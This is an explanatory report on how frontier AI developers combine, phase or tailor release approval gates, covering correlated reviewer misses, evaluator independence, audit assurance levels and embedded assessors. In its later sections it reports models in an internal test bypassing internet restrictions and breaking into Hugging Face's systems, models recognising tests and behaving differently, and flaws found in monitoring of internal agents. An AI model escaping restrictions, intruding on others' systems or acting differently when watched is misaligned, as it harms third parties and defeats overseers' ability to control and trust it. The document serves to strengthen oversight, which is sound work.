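# Combining or phasing approval gates for frontier AI model releases without losing independent review

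## What an approval gate is and how a frontier model passes through several

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of pledges made by sixteen companies in May 2024 and archived by AGORA, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer trains such a model over months and then offers it as a chatbot, as a service that other firms build on, or as an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own using software tools.

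A frontier model's generality makes it risky. A model that helps a biologist troubleshoot an experiment may also help someone make a pathogen, and one that finds flaws in its owner's software can find them in other people's. METR, an organisation that tests models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Policies differ on how large a harm must be to count, even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal duties, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

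A developer makes up to five separate decisions in releasing a model, and most of them give more people access to it than the one before.

The earliest gate is the decision whether to continue training. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A month later OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this type.

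Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model. Outsiders know least about this decision, although the most advanced systems are often used internally first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that companies may largely lack internal governance for internal deployment. The developer then gives access to selected outside users in a limited release, and to the public or any paying customer in a general release.

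The last decision, which many developers never make, is to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Until then, the developer runs the model on its own or its partners' machines and can switch it off. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone who has one can run the model and remove its built-in protections with further training. This decision arises for quite capable models. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

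Developers divide this path differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

### Gates, thresholds and safeguards

An approval gate is a point that a model may not pass until a named person or body has reviewed stated evidence and agreed. Many reviews do not meet this definition. Test results that a safety team publishes a week after launch inform readers, but they are not a gate. A committee that meets before launch is not a gate either if the product team may ignore it.

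A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger protection, so reaching one changes what a model needs to pass a gate. OpenAI uses two levels. "High" means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards before deployment. "Critical" means that a model may open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to sell the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. The company had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

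Other developers withhold a model or stop developing it once it reaches a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues contrast such policies with those in which each successive threshold requires a specific standard of protection.

Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, limiting who gets access, and protecting the weights from theft. Bengio's panel reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, which is why developers combine several kinds. A reviewer at a gate therefore has to judge both how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards and how well the safeguards work.

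### Who does what at a gate

Every approval involves four jobs. Someone runs tests and writes up the results as evidence. Someone reviews the evidence and looks for gaps. Someone decides whether to approve. Someone oversees that decision and can ask for reasons and perhaps reverse it.

On paper, OpenAI keeps the four roles separate. Staff compile a report on a model's capabilities and, where a threshold requires it, another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. This division is almost as old as the company's policy. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) described an advisory group, a leadership that makes decisions and a board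 with a veto.

Separate jobs do not make reviewers independent, though. Independent review here means review by people who did not build the model, do not gain from its release and can report an unwelcome finding. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members to one-year terms and may make decisions without the group's participation. The group may still be rigorous, but its members work for the company that will sell the model.

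Outsiders could do any of the four jobs. An evaluator can produce evidence or criticise the developer's evidence. A regulator could make the decision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes "release gate regulation", under which a government body would either authorise the deployment of high-risk models based on independent tests or require more tests, safeguards or training.

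### One model, four gates

Take an invented model, Heron, whose developer keeps the weights to itself and so has four gates.

| Gate | Question | Evidence | Who reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training | Is it safe to make the half-trained model stronger? | Tests of a mid-training copy; checks on the security of the training systems | Safety staff | Head of research |
| Internal deployment | May 2,000 employees let it write and run code on company systems? | Tests for deception and sabotage; a trial of the monitoring | Internal safety committee | Chief executive |
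| Limited release | May 40 vetted companies use it? | Tests of its skill in biology and hacking; the record of two months' internal use | An outside evaluator, then the safety committee | Chief executive |
| General release | May anyone with a credit card use it? | Attempts to break the safeguards; misuse reports from the 40 companies | Safety committee | Chief executive, whom the board can overrule |

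Each of these reviews has six properties: its question, its evidence, its reviewer, its timing, its power over the decision, and the record it leaves. The table gives most of them. As its evidence column shows, the two later gates use evidence from experience with the model after it passed the earlier ones.

*Combining* gates means answering in one review, or one document, questions that separate reviews used to answer. Suppose the developer merges the gates for internal deployment and limited release, so that Heron now passes three gates. The tests for deception and for hacking skill can go in one file with no loss, but the file cannot include the record of two months' internal use, because that use has not happened yet. Whether the outside evaluator still takes part depends on how the developer staffs the merged review, which an organisation chart does not show. If the evaluator keeps a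 seat, an outsider sees Heron earlier than before, which is an improvement. If the developer keeps only the internal committee's members, nobody from outside reviews Heron before the public gets it.

*Phasing* gates means splitting one approval into several, each allowing wider use of the model than the last. The developer might divide Heron's general release into three stages, opening it to paying subscribers first, free users a month later, and then firms that want to build automated agents on the model. Heron would then pass six gates. A mistake at the first new gate would reach fewer people, and reviewers at the next could study how those people used the model. But each step is small and so easier to approve without careful review, and by the last one the developer has customers who will complain if it stops the release.

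*Tailoring* means adjusting the number, depth or order of reviews to a particular model's risk. Four months later, the developer builds Heron Mini, a cheaper model trained on Heron's outputs. It tests below every threshold, so the developer skips the limited release, which also removes the outside evaluator's review. Tailoring can also add reviews. If Heron itself had crossed a hacking threshold, the developer might have added a gate with government testers. Either way, someone must first decide what sort of model it is. That decision is itself a small approval, and it usually rests on less evidence than the reviews it removes. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes this decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

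### Where the gates came from

Gates of this kind date from 2023, when METR proposed that developers publish frontier safety policies. Anthropic released the first, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that September. OpenAI followed in December with a framework that already set different risk limits for different decisions. MediaNama reported that a model scoring "medium" or lower on risk after safeguards could be deployed, while one scoring "high" could be developed further but not deployed. Google DeepMind published its own policy before the Seoul summit.

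At Seoul the practice spread from three companies to sixteen, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The pledges were voluntary, and companies were to consider outsiders' evaluations only "as appropriate".

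By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. A review under the three policies without deployment conditions is hard to call a gate. California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the EU has a code of practice for the most capable models. Companies also keep revising their own policies, and OpenAI was preparing to change its framework again in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

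### Why developers want fewer gates, and what they could lose

Some of the work is duplicated. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks overlap, and it wrote the newer one so that a single document would address both California's law and the EU's code. It also expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those already in place for earlier models. A committee that examines the same filter for the fifth time in a year will probably learn little.

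Separate reviews can also take too long, because developers now release models weeks apart. If each of Heron's four reviews takes two weeks, all four take eight, and a developer that releases a model every six weeks will submit a second before the first has cleared. The same people then have to review both. By 2025, OpenAI was citing more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, checked by occasional deeper investigations. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the later edition of the Bengio panel's report, describes a trade-off between speed to market and thorough testing, which gets worse when models game the tests. Two careful reviews may well be worth more than four hurried ones. This seems to me the better of the two arguments, since duplicate paperwork wastes money while a rushed test can pass a dangerous model.

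One objection to all this is that a gate may be the only point where someone outside the product team reviews the model. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI brings in third parties to test capabilities only if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". When outside review is that occasional, the number of gates is a poor guide to how much of it a change removes. Heron's developer could drop the limited-release gate and report a modest cut from four reviews to three, even though outside reviews had gone from one to none.

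Outsiders can also work between gates. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements promising Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal models and systems. Depending on the assessment, these evaluators may see unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. METR's two assessments focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, well before any customer is involved. As ITPro describes the agreements, they provide for assessment and public reporting, but not a say in whether a model ships. Evaluators with this much access could make some later reviews redundant, provided that the decision-makers at the remaining gates must read their findings first.

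## When a second review catches what the first one missed

A developer loses little by dropping a late review that would only have confirmed what earlier reviewers found, but it loses a real check if the review would have caught a flaw they missed. An extra review can add *coverage*, by examining a question that no other review covers, or *redundancy*, by re-examining a question in case the earlier answer was wrong.

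Suppose Heron's developer holds two reviews before the limited release. A capability review tests whether Heron, with its safeguards off, could help a novice make a pathogen. A safeguards review tests whether a determined user could get past the filters that block such help. The developer needs both because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. If the developer merges the reviews and the biology tests overrun, reviewers may give the filters one page at the end of the report without having properly tested them.

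Now suppose the developer tests Heron's hacking skill before internal use and again before general release, and decides to drop the second test. The developer still has an answer to every question but has given up redundancy. If the first test's answer was wrong, nobody will find out before the public has the model.

Dropping the only review that looks for a certain kind of flaw usually does more harm than dropping a repeat test. If each review misses one in five of the flaws it looks for, a hole in the filters gets past the safeguards review 20% of the time. Without that review, it gets through nearly every time. Dropping a repeat test raises the chance of a miss only to 20%, from a lower starting point that depends on whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same things.

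### The chance that both reviewers miss

One reviewer misses a flaw with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability p₁p₂. Usually the misses are related, and the correlation ρ measures how closely. A ρ of 0 means they are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means the two reviewers always miss the same flaws.

To bring ρ into the sum, score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both reviewers miss, minus p₁p₂. Each score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so rearranging gives:

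P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use this model for audits of AI agents. With p₁ and p₂ both at 0.2, the square root comes to 0.16, and the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both miss | Chance that the second reviewer misses a flaw the first one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
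| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

At ρ = 0.5, a reviewer who catches 80% of flaws when working alone catches only 40% of the flaws a colleague missed.

This is the best argument for merging. If the developer pools the two reviewers' time, staff and computing budget into one review that misses 10%, that review does better than two correlated reviews that together miss 12%, though far worse than two independent reviews, which together miss 4%. With these numbers, merging does better only when the correlation is above 0.375. But pooling resources does not guarantee that the miss rate will halve, and a developer that wants to save time has a reason to assume that it will.

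Adding more reviewers of the same sort helps little. Suppose all such reviewers miss the same one flaw in nine, and each independently misses a tenth of the rest. Each then misses 20% of flaws, and the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is 0.5. Two of these reviewers together miss 12%, three miss 11.2%, and no number of them can get below 11.1%. Ghanem and Al-Bander reach the same conclusion with a model from reliability engineering, in which the components that reviewers share limit how low the panel's miss rate can go. If the third reviewer also missed 20%, but those misses were unrelated to the first two reviewers' misses, the three together would miss only 2.4%.

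Nobody can look up ρ for a pair of AI safety reviewers. Even in nuclear engineering, which has a standard handbook for estimating human error, the numbers are guesses. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe the handbook's five levels of dependence between one person's error and the next, from zero to complete. "High" dependence corresponds to ρ = 0.5 when the two error rates are equal. The handbook gives no documented basis for the levels, and engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated dependence from students running a simulated reactor start-up. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, each based on only one or two joint failures. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing two arrangements than for predicting how many flaws either will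 let through.

### What an extra veto costs

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and block models that are safe enough. If two independent reviewers each wrongly block 10% of acceptable models and either can stop a release, they block 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of acceptable models. Four such reviewers would block 34%. When reviewers' errors are correlated, a second review wrongly blocks fewer additional models but also catches fewer unsafe ones. At ρ = 0.5, two reviewers wrongly block 14.5%.

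Many breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, and the second reading can find more cancers but also cause more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms in a programme whose second readers could not see the first verdict. Single reading led to 2,928 recalls for further tests and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. This increased the number of cancers found by 13% and recalls by 21%, and 530 of the extra women went through a worrying appointment that found no cancer.

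A screening programme can send disagreements to a third reader instead of letting either reader decide alone. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that this reduces recalls while missing very few additional cancers. An AI developer could do the same with disputed releases. How much it should worry about wrong blocks depends on the gate. Wrongly blocking a limited release delays it by some weeks and requires some more tests, but publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so a second veto is easier to justify for that decision.

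### Why reviewers miss the same things

The most obvious reason two reviews miss the same error is that they share evidence. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a check in which two programs, using different languages and data structures, each calculated seven counts from a satellite catalogue for publication. The programs agreed on all seven, but three counts were wrong, one of them more than four times too high, because both programs imported the same list of definitions, which had the catalogue's status codes wrong. The team then corrected the list from the documentation and still misread two codes. Similarly, if Heron's developer scores a hacking test with a faulty grading rule, every committee that reads the score inherits the error, however carefully it reads.

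*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates panels of three AI reviewers in which two votes decide the outcome. When a single fault corrupted what the reviewers observed, the panel's failure rate on unsafe tasks rose from 0.4% to 99.6%. The increase was so large partly because of the set-up, in which the fault misled each reviewer more than nine times in ten. But the result does show that voting helps little when all the reviewers see the same bad data.

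Reviewers who share no data can also have the same blind spots if they work the same way. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues proved in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000) that applying one method twice always does worse than independence would predict, unless every fault is equally hard to find. A fault that the first attempt missed is probably hard for that method to find, so the second attempt will probably miss it too. Two different methods can do better than independence would predict if the faults that are hard for one to find are easy for the other.

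Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on two railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 ran tests on it. They worked alone, and the paper calculates from their individual miss rates what pairs of them would have missed:

| Checks applied | Faults missed | Prediction if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading twice | 24.4% | 18.1% |
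| Testing twice | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One of each | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Combining code reading with testing worked best, even though testing was the weaker method. Code readers missed 70% of the faults that involved labels for train routes, while testers missed only 29%. Testers did worse on the other faults, missing 55% against the readers' 33%. These are best-case figures, since people who actually work in pairs can influence each other. They suggest that Heron's developer would lose less by cancelling a second run of an automated hacking test than by cancelling a week in which human experts try to use the model for an attack.

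AI systems that review other AI systems have a version of the same problem, because many derive from the same underlying models. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly as much information as two independent ones. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites work in which polling several models amplified their shared misconceptions. If a developer uses one of its own models to grade Heron's answers and another to check the grades, the second model may therefore add little information.

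Sharing an employer has a similar effect on people. If the company has fixed a launch date, a finding that would delay the launch is awkward for every reviewer it employs, and they may all be slow to notice the problem.

A second reviewer may also be anchored by the first reviewer's verdict. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1,119,191 women in England, where some screening centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision and others hid it. Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader had asked for more tests, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had found nothing, the second asked for more tests in 2.3% of cases whether or not they could see the decision. This is mildly reassuring for release gates, where the dangerous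 error is to copy an approval.

The effect on how many cancers are found is less clear. Cooper and colleagues saw no definite change, though the centres may have differed in other ways. They also cite a Dutch study in which pairs of readers found 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's verdict and 76% when they could. In Scotland, de Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more often with a colleague more experienced than themselves, again with no significant link to the cancer detection rate. Anchoring makes reviewers agree more, but it is unclear whether it makes them catch less. Having the second reviewer write down a verdict before reading the first one is so easy that a developer might as well do it.

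### What happens when a rule demands two signatures

Reviewers may also relax because they know somebody else is checking. The best evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a drug before giving it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports on observers who watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such as the dose to expect.

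For these doses, the researchers found no significant link between double checking and fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. When the second check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps people take more care over a check they have chosen, or careful nurses choose more checks. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

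*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, explains how this happens. The rule required two signatures, and nurses who were short of time could satisfy it with a quick look together. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. A committee that has just approved four similar models could easily think the same way about a fifth.

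Separate checks may well catch more errors. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses in a simulation caught more errors than nurses working alone, though the pairs still missed many. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed thirteen studies and judged the evidence insufficient, partly because only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from influenced ones. Staff still seem attached to double checks. In a survey of cancer nurses, *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, nearly half agreed that two colleagues sometimes make the same error, but only 7% thought there were too many checks.

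A drug check takes minutes and a model review takes weeks, so the numbers will not carry over. But model reviews could probably fail in the same way the drug checks did, with a second person taking part as the rule required but not taking a second look at the evidence.

### Six properties and a test

Someone who wants to know whether a merger keeps a check should therefore look past the number of reviewers and compare the old and new reviews property by property. A merged process preserves a check only if each of the six properties (question, evidence, reviewer, timing, power and record) survives, or the developer replaces it with something as strong. For Heron's merged capability and safeguards review, the comparison might look like this:

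| Property | How the merger could lose it | What would be as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The filters get one page in a report about biology | A separate section on the filters, with its own pass mark |
| Evidence | Everyone reads the same set of test results | The safeguards reviewer runs some tests of their own |
| Reviewer | The outside evaluator drops out | Another outsider with equal skill and access |
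| Timing | The review takes place before the final filters are ready | A further check on the finished filters before release |
| Power | A veto becomes one vote in five | The safeguards reviewer keeps a veto on the filters |
| Record | One agreed summary hides a disagreement | Each reviewer signs a separate conclusion |

The question each reviewer must answer determines which flaws the review covers. How often both reviews miss the same flaw depends largely on the evidence they use and who conducts them, and also on timing if one reviewer sees the other's verdict first. The reviewers' power and the record of their findings affect what happens after someone finds a flaw.

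In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) arrive at many of the same requirements for outside audits of AI developers, including deep access, freedom from commercial influence and reports that state their scope and reasoning. They add that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, so auditors should state the conditions each finding depends on and treat it as expired when those conditions no longer hold. A merged review that relies on an old test result needs to do the same for that result.

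All six properties are required because a strong one does not make up for a missing one. A reviewer who has a veto but no evidence can only guess when to use it. Full evidence is not enough either if the reviewer has no power and can only complain. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same logic when they grade an audit on three kinds of independence and use the lowest grade as the result. The hospital rule would have passed on most of the six because nurses asked the right question at the right time and left two signatures. But it failed on evidence, and the second check had no measurable benefit.

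The test allows a merger that replaces two correlated reviews, which together miss 12% of flaws, with one that misses 10%, because a better review of the same question can catch as much as the two it replaces. But the developer should have to show that the new review is better. It could use the method of the railway experiment, which is to plant known flaws in the material, have the reviewers work separately, and count what each misses and what both miss. Those counts would give rough values for p₁, p₂ and ρ. With fifty planted flaws, 12% is six misses and 10% is five, so a trial of that size could not reliably separate the two. It could distinguish a pair of reviewers who miss 4% from a pair who miss 20%, provided that the planted flaws resemble real ones.

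## How independent different reviewers are, and what they are allowed to see

A developer that wants to replace a reviewer with an equally good one has to know what the old one could see and do. Two reviewers can both be called "independent" and still differ, because independence has several parts and a reviewer can have some without the rest. An evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still rely on it for every document, and an employee with access to every document may need the chief executive's goodwill to keep the job. The useful details are who picks and pays the reviewer, who chooses the question and the evidence, and who can block the release of the findings.

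Reviewers farther from the product team are usually freer to object but have access to less information. The table starts with the reviewers closest to the team and is based on OpenAI's arrangements where the company has published them.

| Reviewer | Who chooses it | What it sees | How long it has | Who gets its findings | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal advisory group | The company's leaders | Staff reports on capabilities and safeguards | Standing body with one-year terms | The chief executive | No, it recommends |
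| Internal audit | The company, with the board approving its plan | In principle, anything in the company | Anything from a yearly review to continuous work | The board | No, but it can alert the board |
| Board committee | The board | What managers and assessors send it | Standing body | The full board | The board can reverse a decision |
| Outside evaluator | The developer | Usually the model alone | Days or weeks | The developer, and the public if the terms allow | No |
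| Embedded assessor | The developer | Selected internal systems, documents and staff | Six days to four months so far | The developer, sometimes its board, and the public in part | No |

### Staff, auditors and directors

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask the engineer who ran a test what went wrong with it, which few outsiders can do. But the company's leaders can decide without the group, so a member who objects can only try to persuade them.

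Internal auditors also work for the company, but report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Listed companies and banks have had them for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was auditing AI developers' governance or their compliance with their safety policies. Outside evaluations covered particular capabilities and safeguards, and security certificates covered other narrow technical claims.

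An internal audit could examine the model itself, the systems around it or the company's governance. A model audit might check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities measure what they are supposed to. Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as the most direct source of evidence of danger, but also the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date, since people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of weights, cost less and stay valid longer. Governance audits, which cover board oversight, the handling of warnings and the release gates themselves, cost the least and stay valid longest.

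For Heron, a governance auditor would check that the safety committee met before each decision, that its members had the outside evaluator's report, and that somebody recorded the reasons when the chief executive overruled the committee. The auditor could catch a developer that merges two gates on paper and quietly stops inviting the evaluator, but would not notice a faulty grading rule in the hacking test. A governance audit therefore cannot replace a technical review.

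How much an auditor can find also depends on access. An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts can confirm that a gate exists, but checking whether it works requires incident records and staff interviews, and often logs and code. Companies worry about leaks, which favours in-house auditors, but these raise more doubts about independence. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which an employed chief auditor brings in outside specialists and members have different levels of access to sensitive material.

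The frequency of audits matters too. The same paper cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would be released between yearly audits. Yearly audits may be enough for governance, which changes slowly, but a yearly check of a model's filters would be out of date most of the time. The EU's code of practice requires developers to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board, but it lets them choose who does the work.

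Directors have more power than auditors, and OpenAI's directors also have an unusual duty. When they make safety and security decisions, they must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this concession before they let the restructuring go ahead. The rule formally excludes profit from these decisions, but directors still need evidence to make them well. If a board hears about a model only from managers, it will find it hard to tell when they have left something out.

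### Outside evaluators before a launch

Anthropic and Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, decide for themselves whether an outsider tests a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes similarly loose promises from both. The law has begun to narrow that choice. The EU's code requires developers who sign it to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with it.

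An outside evaluator typically queries a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, through the same kind of API that paying customers use. Some evaluators also get a version without the usual refusals. This access lets evaluators test what the model can do, but they can't see how the developer uses it internally or whether anyone reads the alerts from the developer's monitoring system.

Outside evaluators have little time to test models. METR had about three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year. In 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, had eight days with GPT-5.5. Eight days may be plenty for running a prepared set of questions, but they leave little time to design new tests when an answer looks odd, and investigating such answers is often the best reason to have an outside evaluator.

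The version reviewers test matters as much as the number of days they have to test it. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Early testing leaves the developer time to fix problems, but only tests of the final version show what the public will get. The UK's AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards with six hours of expert work. OpenAI reported a fix, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final configuration.

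Even a long test of the final version comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, models bypassed internet restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No test just before launch could have prevented that. Apollo, which tests models for *scheming* (covertly working against their developers' intentions), adds that the danger also depends on a company's procedures, and that models may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo would gain work from the deeper access it recommends, but the Hugging Face case supports its point about timing.

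Developers also have a lot of influence over what evaluators ask and publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. Checking these claims is useful, but the company still decides which claims to make. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

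A delay of this kind is sensible for a hole in a filter, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it. It is harder to defend for a finding that the company's tests for deception are weak, because publishing that would not help anyone carry out an attack. If the delay runs past the launch date, the model is released before the public is warned. An agreement could avoid this by letting the evaluator announce that a serious problem is still open without describing it.

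An evaluator without a veto can still refuse to take part. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, according to the list of past work in Apollo's *Scheming research*. Readers can at least see from a public refusal that a check is missing, but the refusal does not oblige the developer to wait.

### Four levels of assurance

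Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much trust an outside audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

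At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take still less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and call for research and pilots to change that.

Several audits at a lower level on this scale do not equal one at a higher level. Suppose Heron's developer gives two auditors the same list of where its staff use the model, and the list leaves out one research team. Both auditors confirm that monitoring covers everything on the list, and both miss the team. One auditor with access to the company's computing records would have a good chance of finding it. A developer that replaces two AAL-1 audits with one at AAL-2 could therefore get a stronger check, provided that the single auditor asks the questions that both earlier audits asked.

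Deep access is of little use if the auditor has a reason to go easy on the company. If Heron's developer can choose among three audit firms, and everyone knows which is the most lenient, the other two will be tempted to relax their standards. Brundage and colleagues call this shopping for favourable auditors and would limit it with standard terms of engagement. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and industry, in either direction, so that they don't review a company while hoping for a job there.

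Payment is harder to fix, because a company that pays its auditor can stop paying, and few others have both the money and the motive to take over. The paper calls for work on alternatives and proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. Until something like it exists, readers mostly have to rely on what evaluators disclose about themselves.

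### Working inside the developer

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. The arrangement is meant to combine an outsider's independence with an insider's knowledge. Charnock and colleagues propose giving assessors the same access as an employee doing similar risk assessments or a senior alignment researcher. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

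The main benefit is that such an assessor can examine the company as well as the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with three subjects. The first is whether monitoring covers the important things that AI agents do inside the company, and whether staff follow up its alerts. The second is whether agents can get around their restrictions. The third is alignment, meaning whether a model shows behaviour such as deception at any stage of its life, including training. Working on site may also protect secrets better than remote testing, because sensitive material never has to leave the building.

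METR ran the first assessment of this type in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. This is decent evidence that a short review by an outsider can find problems insiders have missed, although we can infer little about the rest from one person's test of part of one system.

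In one of two exercises at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had two days on site at first and six in total after OpenAI invited them back. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Because there was so much material, they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

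The other exercise tested OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators were not allowed to disclose any removals, so readers cannot tell whether the summary is complete.

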